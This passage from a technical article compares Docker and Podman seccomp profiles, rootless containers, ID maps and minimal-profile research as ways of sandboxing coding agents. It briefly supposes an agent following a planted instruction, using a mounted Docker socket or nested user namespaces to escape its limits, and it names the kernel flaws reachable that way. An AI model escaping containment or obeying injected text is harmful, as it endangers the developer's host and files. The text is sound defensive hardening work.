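Podman never allowed io_uring. In the discussion that martinetd started, Podman developer Luap99 expected programs to fall back to older ways of reading and writing, because io_uring was still fairly new. Both engines still allow an older asynchronous interface, `io_submit`. But some software does need io_uring. In *testenv*, osmith imported Podman's profile into a test suite for mobile-network software so that a later change could enable io_uring. The block will seldom affect a typical coding agent unless the agent is working on a program that uses io_uring directly.

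### Podman's profile compared with Docker's

Pyrgiotis's saved copy of Podman's profile dates from 10 June 2024. It allows every container to make 369 named system calls, compared with 363 in containerd's file. The two lists differ by 46 names.

Podman's list has 26 names that containerd's lacks. On kernel 4.8 and later, containerd's profile also allows three of these, `ptrace` and the two memory calls. Fifteen of the other 23 concern namespaces or mounts.

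Another 20 calls appear only in containerd's list. Eleven of them were added in Linux 6.8 or later and are missing from Podman's file. Podman explicitly blocks the other nine, including `vmsplice`, which moves data between memory and a pipe, and several newer calls for waiting on locks. Podman's filter therefore blocks some recent calls that containerd's allows, but it allows more of the calls that change how a process is isolated.

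| Call | Docker | Podman, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| `clone` | Allows it, except to create namespaces | Allows it |
| `clone3` | Answers "not implemented" | Allows it |
| `unshare` | Refuses it without SYS_ADMIN | Allows it |
| `mount`, `umount2` | Refuses them without SYS_ADMIN | Allows them |
| `setns` | Refuses it without SYS_ADMIN | Has conflicting rules |
| `pivot_root` | Refuses it | Allows it |
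| `keyctl` | Refuses it | Allows it |
| `add_key`, `request_key` | Refuses them | Refuses them |
| `reboot` | Refuses it without SYS_BOOT | Allows it |
| `io_uring_setup` | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| `socket` | Refuses several address families | Refuses only audit sockets, without AUDIT_WRITE |

The file contains conflicting rules for `setns`, which moves a process into an existing namespace. One rule allows the call for all containers, and a later one blocks it for containers without CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The result depends on how the engine's software combines the two rules, so an operator who cares about this call should test it.

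Podman's filter lets any process call `reboot` or `mount`, but in a default container the kernel's capability check still refuses a direct attempt.

A process can get around that check by creating a user namespace. martinetd found that a process in an ordinary Podman container on Fedora, Debian and Alpine hosts could create a user namespace and a network namespace, then act as network administrator inside them. SELinux on Fedora and AppArmor on Debian did not prevent this. The process can then reach firewall code in the host's kernel that normally requires a capability, although it gains no direct power over the host's network.

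Podman removes CAP_NET_RAW by default, but a process can get around this by creating its own user and network namespaces. It can open packet sockets there and reach the kernel code that contained CVE-2020-14386. Root in a default Docker container can also reach that code, but an ordinary user normally can't because Docker's seccomp filter blocks new namespaces. Docker's defaults are therefore stricter here for an agent that runs as an ordinary user.

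The two engines also return different errors for blocked calls. Docker usually returns "operation not permitted", while Podman usually returns "function not implemented" and keeps "operation not permitted" for a list of named calls. The choice affects software that tries a new call and falls back to an old one. FreeIPA's *seccomp profile* made the same change as Podman because programs could not otherwise tell whether the kernel supported a call, which had often caused the C library to fail inside containers.

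### Why Podman leaves namespaces open

Podman's default seccomp profile came to allow `unshare` partly by accident. According to martinetd, developers once tried to reserve the call for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but it was also on the general allowlist. A later clean-up removed the stricter entry and kept the general one.

The maintainers nevertheless defended the result. Daniel Walsh, who had also worked on Podman's capability list, argued that people often run Podman inside a Podman container, which requires both `unshare` and `mount`. Docker users tend to pass the host's Docker socket into the container instead, which requires neither call. This is hardly safer, because anyone who controls the socket of a rootful Docker can start a privileged container on the host. Walsh also pointed out that ordinary users on most Linux systems can already make these calls, so researchers watch the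 code behind them closely.

Walsh worried mainly about how people respond to errors. Few users can work out that a seccomp rule caused a failure, and fewer will write their own profile. In Walsh's experience, users instead turn seccomp off or start a privileged container, which is worse than a slightly loose filter.

The developer martinetd, who maintained a kernel at work, countered that they had to fix a security flaw in netfilter, the kernel's firewall code, every few months. Attackers who follow the fixes can write an exploit before everyone has updated. Another developer, sbrivio-rh, admitted introducing one of these flaws but still opposed a general block. Some programs use namespaces to sandbox themselves, and a block might discourage that.

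Walsh's argument about users is persuasive for a default that has to suit everybody, but it is weaker for an agent container, because the agent may run hostile code and most coding tasks don't involve starting containers inside containers. The main exceptions are agents that build container images or run programs with their own namespace sandbox, such as some browsers. For other agents, Docker's treatment of `unshare` and `mount` is better, and Podman users can adopt it by configuring Podman to use Docker's profile.

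Walsh welcomed the idea of shipping a second, stricter profile that users could select, and in September 2024 he was still inviting someone to contribute one. Luap99 was open to tightening the default in a major release such as Podman 6. A machine's profile is normally in /usr/share/containers/seccomp.json, unless an administrator has put another in /etc/containers.

### Socket families

Linux supports dozens of socket address families, but most programs use very few. In 2017, Moby's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* allowed only five: local sockets, IPv4, IPv6, netlink (for talking to the kernel) and packet sockets. The developers reasoned that ordinary Linux kernels still include old protocols such as AppleTalk and IPX, whose code gets less scrutiny and may have security flaws. In a post archived by Openwall (2026), Greg Dahlman listed the same five as the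 ones most people would use.

Docker soon withdrew its 2017 rule blocking obsolete socket families. Cormack explained in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* that programs could still open sockets of any family through `socketcall`, because Docker's profile permits 32-bit system calls.

Docker later blocked a single socket family, AF_VSOCK, which virtual machines use to communicate with their host. Even this block broke something for users of the 20.10 series, so neersighted (2022) removed it from that series in December 2022 in *Revert "seccomp: block socket calls to AF_VSOCK in default profile"*.

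Seccomp allows a call if any one rule allows it, which complicated Docker's 2026 block on the cryptographic family, AF_ALG (family 38), because AF_VSOCK (family 40) also had to be blocked. If one rule allowed everything except 38 and another allowed everything except 40, each would let through the family that the other excluded. According to Moby's *Releases*, Docker instead allowed families below 38, family 39, and families above 40.

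Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` as denied, but Docker (2026) reversed that rule in version 29.4.3 because it had broken networking in many 32-bit programs.

On 16 November 2026, version 29.10.0 brought back the idea from 2017. According to the release notes, the default AppArmor and seccomp profiles now both block obsolete socket families. The notes don't name the families.

The AppArmor rule makes this attempt more promising than the one in 2017. AppArmor acts when the kernel creates the socket, so it also covers `socketcall`. On a host without AppArmor, the seccomp rule still stops programs that use the ordinary `socket` call, but a determined attacker can probably bypass it through `socketcall`.

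Podman's 2024 profile blocks neither AF_ALG nor AF_VSOCK. Its only restriction on `socket` stops a process without CAP_AUDIT_WRITE, which Podman no longer grants by default, from opening a netlink socket to the kernel's audit system. These defaults appear not to have changed much by 2026. In January, a post archived by Openwall (2026) named Podman among the projects that still needed to filter AF_VSOCK by default. A test in GCVE's *Deny alg_socket to Containers with SELinux to Mitigate CVE‑2026‑31431* relied on an added SELinux rule to block AF_ALG in a Podman container.

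### The figure of 44 blocked calls

According to Docker's documentation, the default profile disables "around 44" of more than 300 system calls. That figure is very old, since it also appears in a copy of the documentation that treats Ubuntu 15.10 as a recent release.

Docker's current documentation contradicts it. The table of blocked calls there has 55 rows, and Docker says the table covers only the significant ones. Some rows, such as those for `clone` and `socket`, describe calls that the profile blocks only in part, so 55 is not an exact count either. The number depends on the processor, the kernel version and the container's capabilities.

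The number of blocked calls is a weak measure of safety. Blocking ten calls that current kernels no longer contain has no effect, while allowing `unshare` exposes a large amount of kernel code.

### When Kubernetes applies no profile

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, runs a container without a seccomp profile unless someone requests one, according to its *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, written for version 1.30. Whoever defines a pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) can request the RuntimeDefault profile. An administrator can instead start the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each machine, with the option --seccomp-default, which applies RuntimeDefault to every pod on that machine that doesn't specify another profile. The option has been stable since version 1.27, but administrators have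 to turn it on for each machine.

RuntimeDefault is the profile that the machine's container runtime supplies, so it can vary between runtimes and between versions of the same runtime. For example, a change to Docker's profile does not affect a cluster that uses containerd. Privileged containers never get a seccomp filter, even if the pod's author or the administrator sets one.

A team that develops an agent in Docker on a laptop and then moves it to a cluster may therefore lose the filter without seeing any error, because removing restrictions doesn't make programs fail. The "Seccomp" line in /proc/self/status reads 2 if the process has a filter and 0 if it has none.

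## How rootless containers change what root means

Capabilities and seccomp profiles limit what root in a container can do, while a rootless engine changes which host user that root corresponds to. Under Docker's default settings, root in a container also has user ID 0 on the host. If a process running as root escapes the container, it can usually read and overwrite files that belong to the host's administrator. Under a rootless engine, the same process has the host ID of the ordinary user who started the container, so an escape normally gives it only that user's access.

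### How a rootless container starts

Suppose an ordinary user starts an agent container with Podman. Podman first creates a user namespace, inside which it holds every capability.

The new namespace has no ID map yet, and according to the Linux man-pages, system calls that change a process's user ID fail until the namespace has one. The user map goes in a file under /proc called uid_map, and the group map goes in a similar file. A process can write each file only once. An ordinary user may write only one line, which maps that user's own ID to one ID in the namespace.

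Mapping a single ID is enough for some work. *Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers* (2021), a paper about supercomputers, describes the choice of ID in such a map as cosmetic, except for programs that check for specific IDs. But many images contain files that belong to several users, and package managers often switch users while running. Rootless engines therefore call two helper programs, newuidmap and newgidmap, which have the extra privilege needed to map several IDs.

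The files /etc/subuid and /etc/subgid list the additional "subordinate" user and group IDs that each user may use, normally 65,536 of each. According to shadow-utils' *newuidmap(1)*, the helper writes the map only after checking that the caller owns the process and that every requested host ID is in the caller's range. Two users' ranges must not overlap, because otherwise one user's process could gain access to the other's namespace.

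These helpers are the part of a rootless start that runs with extra privileges on the host, so a bug in them can be serious. Group permissions need particular care because they can deny access as well as grant it, so a user who drops a group may be able to open a file that was previously off limits. The kernel therefore makes an ordinary user give up the system call for changing groups before writing a group map. According to *Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers*, newgidmap once had a vulnerability because it did not properly handle the problem of users dropping groups.

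Once the map is in place, the runtime creates the container's other namespaces, mounts the image, reduces the capabilities to the default list, loads the seccomp filter and starts the agent. A "pause" process that only sleeps keeps the user namespace alive for the next container. According to Red Hat, all of a user's Podman containers share this user namespace by default. Two agents started from the same account therefore use the same host IDs, and the ID map does not protect one if the other escapes its container.

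Rootless Docker starts in nearly the same way. A program called RootlessKit creates the user namespace, and both the containers and Docker's daemon (the background process that manages them) run inside it. According to Docker's *Rootless mode*, the two ID-map helpers are the only programs rootless Docker uses that have set-user-ID bits or file capabilities.

### A worked ID map

Each line of an ID map has three numbers: the first ID in the namespace, the first ID on the host, and the number of consecutive IDs to map. A host user with ID 1000 and subordinate IDs from 100000 gets this map:

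| First container ID | First host ID | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100000 | 65536 |

Container root is therefore host user 1000. For any other container ID n, up to 65536,

host ID = 100000 + (n − 1)

Container user 1000 is therefore host user 100999, even though host user 1000 also exists. Host IDs that are not in the map, including the host's root, appear in the container as user 65534, called "nobody".

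The map determines which host files a process can use if the operator mounts them into the container:

| Host file | Owner shown in the container | Container root (host 1000) | Container user 1000 (host 100999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file of user 1000, readable by all | root | Read and write | Read |
| Private SSH key of user 1000 | root | Read and write | None |
| Private file of user 100999 | 1000 | Read and write | Read and write |
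| System file of host root, readable by all | nobody | Read | Read |
| Password file that only host root can read | nobody | None | None |

Container root can open user 100999's private file because its CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE works on files whose owner and group are both mapped into the container's user namespace. The capability has no effect on the password file because that file's owner is not mapped.

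Many images run their program as an ordinary user, which causes a common failure. In Red Hat's example, host user 1000 mounts a directory from home and starts the container as user 1000. The numbers match, but the process is really host user 100999 and gets "permission denied". Red Hat gives three solutions:

- Run the program as container root, which is host user 1000.
- Give the directory to host user 100999, which the :U mount option does automatically. The developer can then no longer manage the files normally from outside the container.
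- Start the container with --userns=keep-id, which maps host user 1000 to container user 1000 through a second, nested user namespace.

The keep-id option suits a coding agent well because the agent runs without root's capabilities and the files it writes belong to the developer. But the agent still has the developer's access to everything mounted in the container, so if it follows a planted instruction, it can delete the whole project.

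An escape is a bigger problem because host user 1000 on a laptop is usually the developer, whose account holds SSH keys, browser sessions and cloud passwords. Rey warns in *Podman*, a guide for users of the graphical tool Podman Desktop, that rootless operation is "not a complete boundary" for this reason. Running agents under a separate host account solves much of the problem. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes such a setup on GNOME's build machines, where a dedicated user called podman runs the containers.

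### Why the same capability is worth less

A rootless engine can give a container the same default capabilities as a rootful one, and /proc/self/status can show the same bitmask. But a capability applies only in the user namespace where the process holds it and in namespaces nested below it.

Every non-user namespace, such as a network or mount namespace, belongs to the user namespace in which its creator was running. When a process tries to change the hostname, the kernel checks whether it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its hostname namespace. Root in a rootless container passes this check if it has the capability, because the runtime created the hostname namespace inside the container's user namespace. It can't change the host's hostname, which belongs to the initial user namespace, where the process has no capabilities.

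Clocks, kernel modules and device nodes belong to no namespace, so a process needs the relevant capability in the initial user namespace to set, load or create them. The effect on a container depends on the capability:

| Capability | Under rootful Docker | In a rootless container |
|---|---|---|
| CHOWN | Gives any reachable file to any user | Works only between IDs in the map |
| DAC_OVERRIDE | Bypasses permissions on any reachable file | Works only if the map has the file's owner and group |
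| SETUID | Switches to any host ID | Switches only to IDs in the map |
| NET_RAW | Opens packet sockets on the container's network | Does the same |
| MKNOD | Creates device nodes | Has no effect |
| SYS_TIME, if added | Sets the host's clock | Has no effect |
| SYS_ADMIN, if added | Mounts disks and much else | Mounts only certain filesystems, such as tmpfs, /proc and overlayfs |

In a rootless container, the capabilities that override file permissions lose the most power. In a mounted directory, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE extends the user's existing access only to files owned by that user's subordinate IDs. CAP_NET_RAW loses much less, because a process that opens a packet socket still reaches the same kernel code as it would in a rootful container.

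If a rootless container shares the host's network, its CAP_NET_RAW capability has no effect there, because the host's network namespace belongs to the initial user namespace. A rootful container sharing that network could use the same capability to read the host's traffic.

The ownership rules also apply to privileged containers. Under rootless Podman, a privileged container still cannot mount a real disk or, according to Podman's manual, create device nodes. An operator who starts an agent with --privileged to get past an error therefore risks much less damage under a rootless engine, although the agent can still reach more kernel code than it could without the flag.

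### Four arrangements compared

Docker also has an option called userns-remap, which keeps the daemon running as root but puts containers in a user namespace and maps their root to a subordinate ID. According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, container ID n becomes the first subordinate ID plus n, so the host IDs differ from those in rootless mode. The table assumes a host user with ID 1000 and subordinate IDs from 100000, and uses the same range for userns-remap.

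| | Rootful Docker | Docker with userns-remap | Rootless Docker | Rootless Podman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Daemon run by root | Daemon run by root | Daemon run by user 1000 | No daemon; runs as user 1000 |
| Container root on the host | 0 | 100000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Container user 1000 on the host | 1000 | 101000 | 100999 | 100999 |
| Who controls the socket | Root and the docker group | Root and the docker group | User 1000 | User 1000, who must first switch it on |
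| Usual network path | Kernel bridge | Kernel bridge | gvisor-tap-vsock | pasta |
| Host ports below 1024 | Yes | Yes | After a change by the administrator | After a change by the administrator |
| Resource limits | Yes | Yes | With cgroup v2 and systemd | With cgroup v2 |
| Device nodes | Yes | No | No | No |

The userns-remap option has one advantage over both rootless engines. A process that escapes from a rootless container has the developer's own ID, but one that escapes under userns-remap runs as host user 100000, an ID that belongs to no person and owns almost nothing outside Docker's storage.

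The weakness of userns-remap is that the daemon still runs as root, so a flaw in the daemon can give an attacker root on the host regardless of the ID map. In May 2026, for example, Docker fixed a flaw in its copy command that let a malicious container run programs as the host's root (CVE-2026-41567). A user who can reach the daemon's socket can also opt out of the mapping. According to Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, the option `--userns=host` turns off the mapping for one container, and privileged containers require it.

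The documentation of gVisor, a tool that isolates containers more strongly, does not count userns-remap as rootless, because the daemon still relies on root. It does not count membership of the docker group either. Anyone in that group can ask the daemon to mount any host directory. Developers commonly mistake this setup for a rootless one, since they can run Docker commands without a password and may assume that Docker has no special power.

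Mounting a rootful Docker socket in an agent's container gives the agent root access to the host, even with userns-remap enabled. A rootless engine's socket gives the agent only the privileges of the user who runs the engine, but the agent can still use it to start a new container without the limits placed on its own.

An agent can also run its own rootless Docker inside a rootful Docker container. But according to Docker's *Tips*, the outer container must be privileged so that seccomp and AppArmor do not interfere. This removes most of the outer container's protection, so "rootless" in the inner image's name is misleading.

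### Checking that an engine is rootless

Installing a rootless engine does not guarantee that containers use it. Rootless Docker can run alongside the system's rootful daemon, which Docker recommends disabling. If the rootful daemon stays enabled, an agent tool configured with its socket would keep using it. When the Docker client is connected to a rootless daemon, "docker info" lists "rootless" among the security options.

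Podman needs a virtual machine on Mac and Windows. The command "podman machine init" sets up a rootless one, but Podman Desktop's dialog for creating a machine has "Machine with root privileges" switched on by default. Rey explains that Kind, a tool for running a small Kubernetes cluster, requires this setting on Windows. A developer who accepts the dialog's defaults therefore gets rootful containers, although Podman is best known for rootless ones. The "podman info" command shows whether Podman is running rootless.

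The virtual machine makes this default less dangerous than it would be on Linux, because container root is root in the virtual machine, not on the Mac or PC. Container root can still reach any of the user's files that the virtual machine shares.

### What rootless engines cannot do as well

Ordinary users cannot attach a virtual network interface to the host's network, so a rootless engine usually passes the container's traffic through a program that runs as the user. Docker changed its default program for this to gvisor-tap-vsock in version 29.5.0, released on 14 May 2026, and its packages no longer install the older slirp4netns. But according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, slirp4netns remains the default on any machine that has it installed, so an upgraded machine may keep using it.

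Docker rates throughput as slow for both. This hardly matters for an agent that calls a language model and downloads a few packages, but it could slow one that downloads large datasets. Since Docker 29.5, a rootless container can avoid the slowdown by sharing the host's network. This is unsuitable for an agent, because the agent can then connect to every service that listens only on the host's loopback address, such as a developer's test database.

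Podman has used pasta by default since version 5.0. Pasta copies the IP address of the host's main interface into the container, so the container cannot reach the host at that address. Docker offers pasta as an experimental option. With pasta, a Docker setting meant to block containers from the host's loopback address had no effect. Docker fixed this in version 29.8.0, on 3 September 2026. Operators who rely on such a setting should test it from inside the container.

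Neither rootless engine can publish a container's port on a host port below 1024 unless the administrator lowers that limit or makes a similar change. This rarely matters for development, where port 8080 works as well as port 80.

Storage is harder on shared systems. According to Podman's manual, rootless mode does not work when the home directory is on NFS, a common network filesystem, or on some parallel filesystems. The file server does not recognize the user's namespace, so it blocks a package manager in the container from creating files owned by another ID. Images with user IDs above the mapped range also fail. On older kernels, Docker and Podman need a slower storage driver in rootless mode, because Docker's overlay2 driver requires Linux 5.11 or later and Podman's native equivalent requires 5.12 or later.

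Rootless Docker ignores the --cpus, --memory and --pids-limit options without an error unless the host uses both version 2 of control groups and the service manager systemd. Even with both, systemd typically lets ordinary users limit only memory and the number of processes. An administrator must change a setting to allow CPU limits too, and Docker documents how. An agent can easily start a runaway build, so the operator should confirm that the limits work before leaving the agent unattended.

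Rootless Docker also does not support AppArmor, so an operator who moves an agent from rootful to rootless Docker on a Debian or Ubuntu host loses the AppArmor rules that block certain socket families even through `socketcall`. The move is still worthwhile in most cases, because removing the root daemon and the host's root ID protects against many more kinds of error than those rules do.

### User namespaces in Kubernetes and OpenShift

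Kubernetes can also run a pod in a user namespace if the pod's hostUsers field is set to false. This resembles userns-remap more than rootless Docker, because the software that manages containers on the host still runs as root, but root in the pod has an unprivileged ID on the host. Kubernetes gives each of these pods its own range of IDs, so a process that escapes from one pod does not share an ID with processes in another. Rootless Podman's default map does not separate containers in this way.

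User namespaces have been generally available in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, since version 4.20, according to a post on dragonsreach.it. OpenShift clusters often let build containers keep CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, according to the same post. Without a user namespace, anyone who can run such a build can become user 0 on the host, although the missing capabilities still limit what that user can do.

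Clusters more often forbid root inside the container altogether. Rey notes that Kubernetes's "restricted" security standard and OpenShift's default policy both require pods to run as a non-root user. This works well for a web server but badly for a coding agent that installs system packages during a task. A user namespace lets the agent install them as root inside the container without being root on the host.

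### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Rootless containers depend on the kernel letting ordinary users create user namespaces. Critics object that a user who creates one gains capabilities such as CAP_NET_ADMIN inside it and can reach kernel code once reserved for root. A flaw in that code can give an attacker root on the host, regardless of any ID map.

Good evidence supports the criticism. Loutfi (2023) writes in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* that 44% of the exploits in a Google report required unprivileged user namespaces. An April 2024 post archived by Openwall observed that many kernel vulnerabilities, including a firewall flaw that attackers had recently exploited (CVE-2024-1086), require CAP_NET_ADMIN in a namespace. SecPod describes a 2026 flaw in the kernel's Open vSwitch networking code (CVE-2026-64531) whose public exploit works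 only if the host permits unprivileged user namespaces. The exploit has records for about 800 kernel builds.

The 44% figure is a share of the exploits Google saw, not a measure of how often real attackers use namespaces. Google (2023) has paid outside researchers for kernel exploits since 2020, with rewards of up to $133,000 from August 2022. Google (2022) offered additional rewards for exploits that did not need unprivileged user namespaces, which gave researchers a reason to avoid them. If the 44% figure comes from that programme, it might have been higher without those additional rewards.

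Murray (2023), in *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions via AppArmor in Ubuntu*, described open access to unprivileged user namespaces as "too much of a security threat" and proposed limiting it to programs that need it. Ubuntu 24.04 turns this restriction on by default. According to a message archived by Openwall, an ordinary program without its own AppArmor profile can still create a user namespace but cannot use any capabilities in it. Ubuntu supplies profiles that exempt common programs such as Chrome.

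Other systems have blunter controls. Debian has a setting that stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Elsewhere, an administrator can set the maximum number of user namespaces to zero. Red Hat's *Understanding user namespaces with rootless containers* says this disables Podman for every non-root user. Rootless Docker then fails to start with the error "no space left on device", which doesn't make the cause clear. On Ubuntu 24.04, rootless Docker works when installed from Docker's package, but users who install it with the script must add an AppArmor profile by hand.

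Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges three ways around the restriction, all found by researchers at the security company Qualys. One problem is that any exempt program that can run arbitrary code passes its exemption on to that code. Container engines are designed to run arbitrary code, so operators should not count on this restriction to stop an agent that is already inside a rootless container.

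Ubuntu did not treat the three bypasses as vulnerabilities, for a reason that is also the main argument for user namespaces. Root in a namespace is "a fictitious state", and the kernel still checks access to host files against the real user's permissions. If the kernel has no bugs, the user gains nothing by creating a namespace. User namespaces also make other software safer, since they help browsers sandbox web pages and, as Ubuntu notes, can replace many set-user-ID programs.

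This defence is right about permissions, but the critics are worried about kernel bugs, of which there are many. Namespaces protect the host well against an error in the container engine or a badly chosen mount. How well they protect it against a kernel flaw depends on what the flaw does. In a test by dragonsreach.it, the Copy Fail exploit ran in a rootless Podman container and gained root only within that container, but a flaw that lets a process rewrite kernel memory can give it root on the host directly.

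### Namespaces inside a rootless container

Much of the dispute is about what the host allows, but an operator can decide separately what the agent may do. The engine needs to create a user namespace before the container starts. The agent usually doesn't need to create one, and the seccomp filter that the engine loads afterwards can block the agent from doing so.

The kernel itself does not stop an agent in a container from creating another user namespace, because it allows up to 32 levels of nesting. The agent does not gain access to more host users, since every ID in the new map must already be in the container's map. But it regains every capability inside the new namespace, and can use them to reach the firewall code where CVE-2024-1086 was found.

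Rootless Docker blocks this route by default because it applies the same built-in seccomp profile as rootful Docker. Google cited this kind of filter as the reason for its bonus, because an exploit that needs a new user namespace does not work from a container that can't create one. Podman's 2024 profile is looser, so an agent in a rootless Podman container can normally create further namespaces.

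Dropping capabilities can't adequately replace the seccomp filter. Since Linux 5.12, a process needs CAP_SETFCAP to map its namespace's user 0 into a nested namespace, so dropping that capability stops root in the container from doing so. But an ordinary user in the container can still map its own ID into a nested namespace and gain the full set of capabilities there.

On a developer's laptop, the browser and other desktop programs probably need user namespaces already, so a rootless engine adds little new exposure. It also removes a root daemon, which makes it the better choice there, preferably with a filter that blocks nested namespaces. The choice is less clear on a server that runs only rootful containers. Its administrator can switch off unprivileged user namespaces for everyone, but would have to switch them back on to adopt rootless containers. Anyone else with an account on the server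 could then reach the extra kernel code without being restricted by the container's seccomp filter. Ubuntu's per-program restriction is useful here despite its gaps, because it can permit the container engine without permitting every other program.

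## What minimal profiles remove and what they break

Docker's default seccomp profile has to suit every image, so it allows far more system calls than most programs make. Researchers have built tools that cut a profile down to what one workload needs. These tools remove many calls from server profiles and rarely break the servers, but they work poorly for agents because they start from a known list of programs.

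### Recording the calls a program makes

The simplest way to build a minimal profile is to run the program, record its system calls and block all the others. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) describes a tool that tests a container automatically and turns the calls it records into a profile, in less than eleven minutes per container. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues noted in *Confine* (2020) that the tool found only 76 calls for the web server nginx.

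A recorded profile misses any system call that the program didn't make during the recording. Ghavamnia and colleagues searched nginx by hand and found three examples. With caching on, nginx uses `unlink` to delete old files only once the cache is full. It uses `lstat` only to list a directory, and `getsockopt` and `getsockname` only to hand its connections to a newer version of itself. A profile recorded on a quiet test server could work for weeks and then break nginx when the cache filled up.

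The system calls and capabilities a container needs also depend on how an operator starts it and what clients do with it. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. The database Redis calls `fsync` only after clients have written data to it. Docker's `--init` option adds a small supervising process that makes two system calls Redis doesn't. If nginx shares the host's network, it needs `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` to listen on port 80.

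The BEACON tool runs each image many times with different options and workloads, and records both capabilities and system calls. Of 167 official Docker images, 85 made at least 5% more distinct system calls when the options varied. Of the 71 images that a standard benchmark could drive, 28 did so when the workload varied. A recording made under one set of conditions is therefore often incomplete.

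The operator can't allow a missed system call in a running container, because a process can tighten its seccomp filter but never loosen it. *Timeloops* (2022) criticises earlier tools for this, since a harmless but unrecorded call can end the program. The operator then has to correct the profile and start a new container.

### Analysing program files

Static analysis avoids the problem of unrecorded calls by reading the program's code without depending on a test workload. Confine, the tool built by Ghavamnia and colleagues, works in four steps:

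1. It starts the container and lists every program that runs in the first 30 seconds.
2. It finds the libraries those programs load and the C library functions they import.
3. It looks up which system calls each of those functions can make, and searches the files for calls made directly.
4. It writes a seccomp profile that blocks everything else.

In tests on 150 Docker images, Confine blocked at least 145 of 326 system calls for about half the images. The number blocked per image ranged from 100 to 219. Docker's default profile at the time blocked 49 calls completely and four partly.

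Four of the 150 images failed because Confine could not analyse three programs written in Go and missed calls that the search engine Elasticsearch made through Java's interface to native code. The other 146 passed, but for most of them the test only checked that the container started, kept running and wrote normal logs. The researchers ran realistic workloads on ten popular images.

Static analysis tends to allow too much because it includes code that a given user will never run. Confine kept 160 system calls for nginx, more than twice as many as the recording captured. *RSDS* (2020) combined both methods and allowed 69% to 86% fewer calls than Docker's default.

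Confine's best-known result is that its profiles block access to 51 known kernel flaws, in addition to 25 that Docker's default profile already covered. But this total combines all 150 images, and a typical container gained much less. Twenty-six of the 51 flaws involve `ioctl`, a general-purpose call for controlling devices, and another two involve `madvise`. Confine could block each of these calls in only one image. Seven flaws were blocked in more than 130 images.

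The researchers also counted a flaw as out of reach if the profile blocked the system calls that lead to the faulty code. They did not run exploits for the 51 flaws.

On 54 images that all the compared tools could handle, about 80% of BEACON's profiles allowed at least 100 fewer system calls than Confine's. Kang and colleagues also checked 45 flaws against 71 images. Based on their counts, Confine protected an average of 60% of images, and BEACON protected 86% or 87%, depending on its settings.

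Much of BEACON's lead on raw-socket flaws comes from dropping CAP_NET_RAW, which an operator can do with one option and no analysis. At least seven flaws on the list require system calls that Docker's default profile already blocks, such as `keyctl`, `mount` and `bpf`. Neither tool protected any image from a flaw in `write`, because every program needs that call.

### Separate profiles for start-up and steady running

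A server often needs powerful system calls only while it starts. It may launch helper programs and open its listening port, then spend months answering requests. *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, a second 2020 paper by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, proposed adding a stricter filter when the server starts answering requests.

A person first has to mark the function where serving begins. The tool then finds which functions the server can reach from there and which system calls they make. This analysis took three minutes for the smallest servers and more than nine hours for Bind, a name server. The table shows how many of 333 system calls remained available under a single profile for the server's whole life and under the stricter filter.

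| Server | One profile | While serving | Can it still start programs while serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | No |
| Apache | 105 | 79 | No |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | Yes |
| Bind | 127 | 85 | No |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | No |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | Yes |

Nginx lost only seven system calls, but one of them was `execve`, which attackers commonly use to open a shell. Across the six servers, the stricter filters blocked access to 53 kernel flaws, including 13 that a single profile did not cover. All six servers answered 100 test requests correctly, though this is a fairly light test.

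In *SysComb*, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) removed the need to change a server's code to switch filters between phases. Their tool loads small programs into the kernel that detect when a server reaches a marked function and then switch its filter. The researchers divided the work of nine servers into four phases. In the serving phase, the filters allowed about 21% fewer system calls than a single filter. For 17 of 45 kernel flaws, the phase filters protected more servers than a single filter did, but only one to four more of the nine for each flaw. SysComb does not work directly with interpreted languages such as Python.

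An agent has no equivalent of a serving phase because it keeps starting new programs until its task is finished. It therefore needs `execve` the whole time, and `execve` is the most valuable call that this method removes.

### How the comparison has changed since 2020

Docker's default profile is now stricter in some ways than the one this research started from. It blocks io_uring and several socket families, so a new minimal profile would improve on it less in those areas.

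An old minimal profile could be worse than Docker's current default. A custom profile replaces the default, and Confine's profiles allow every call they do not name. Confine counted the calls in Linux 4.15, which had neither io_uring nor `clone3`. A Confine profile from 2020 would therefore allow both on a current kernel, but Docker's default blocks them.

A generated profile can also allow calls that were already blocked. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Confine's profiles protected only 3 of 71 images from a flaw in `mount`, probably because Confine keeps the calls Docker uses to set up a container, including `mount`. Starting from the current default profile and removing calls is safer.

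### Why these methods do not suit agents

All these methods depend on knowing which programs will run. Ghavamnia and colleagues say that an administrator who wants to run a new application in the container must first analyse it and update the profile. This is reasonable for a database, but an agent may install a new program every few minutes.

In the standard Ubuntu image, for example, Confine blocked 184 system calls, more than in nginx, probably because the image starts little besides a shell. An agent would go on to install git, Python and a compiler in that image, and the analysis would have covered none of them. Agents often work in operating-system or language images. Kang and colleagues exclude such images from the targets of their method because they assume that reducing the attack surface is not feasible when people normally use the image as a base for something else.

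Confine can analyse the Python interpreter and the libraries it has loaded, which covers ordinary Python code. But an agent can install a package that contains its own compiled library, or write a C program that makes any system call.

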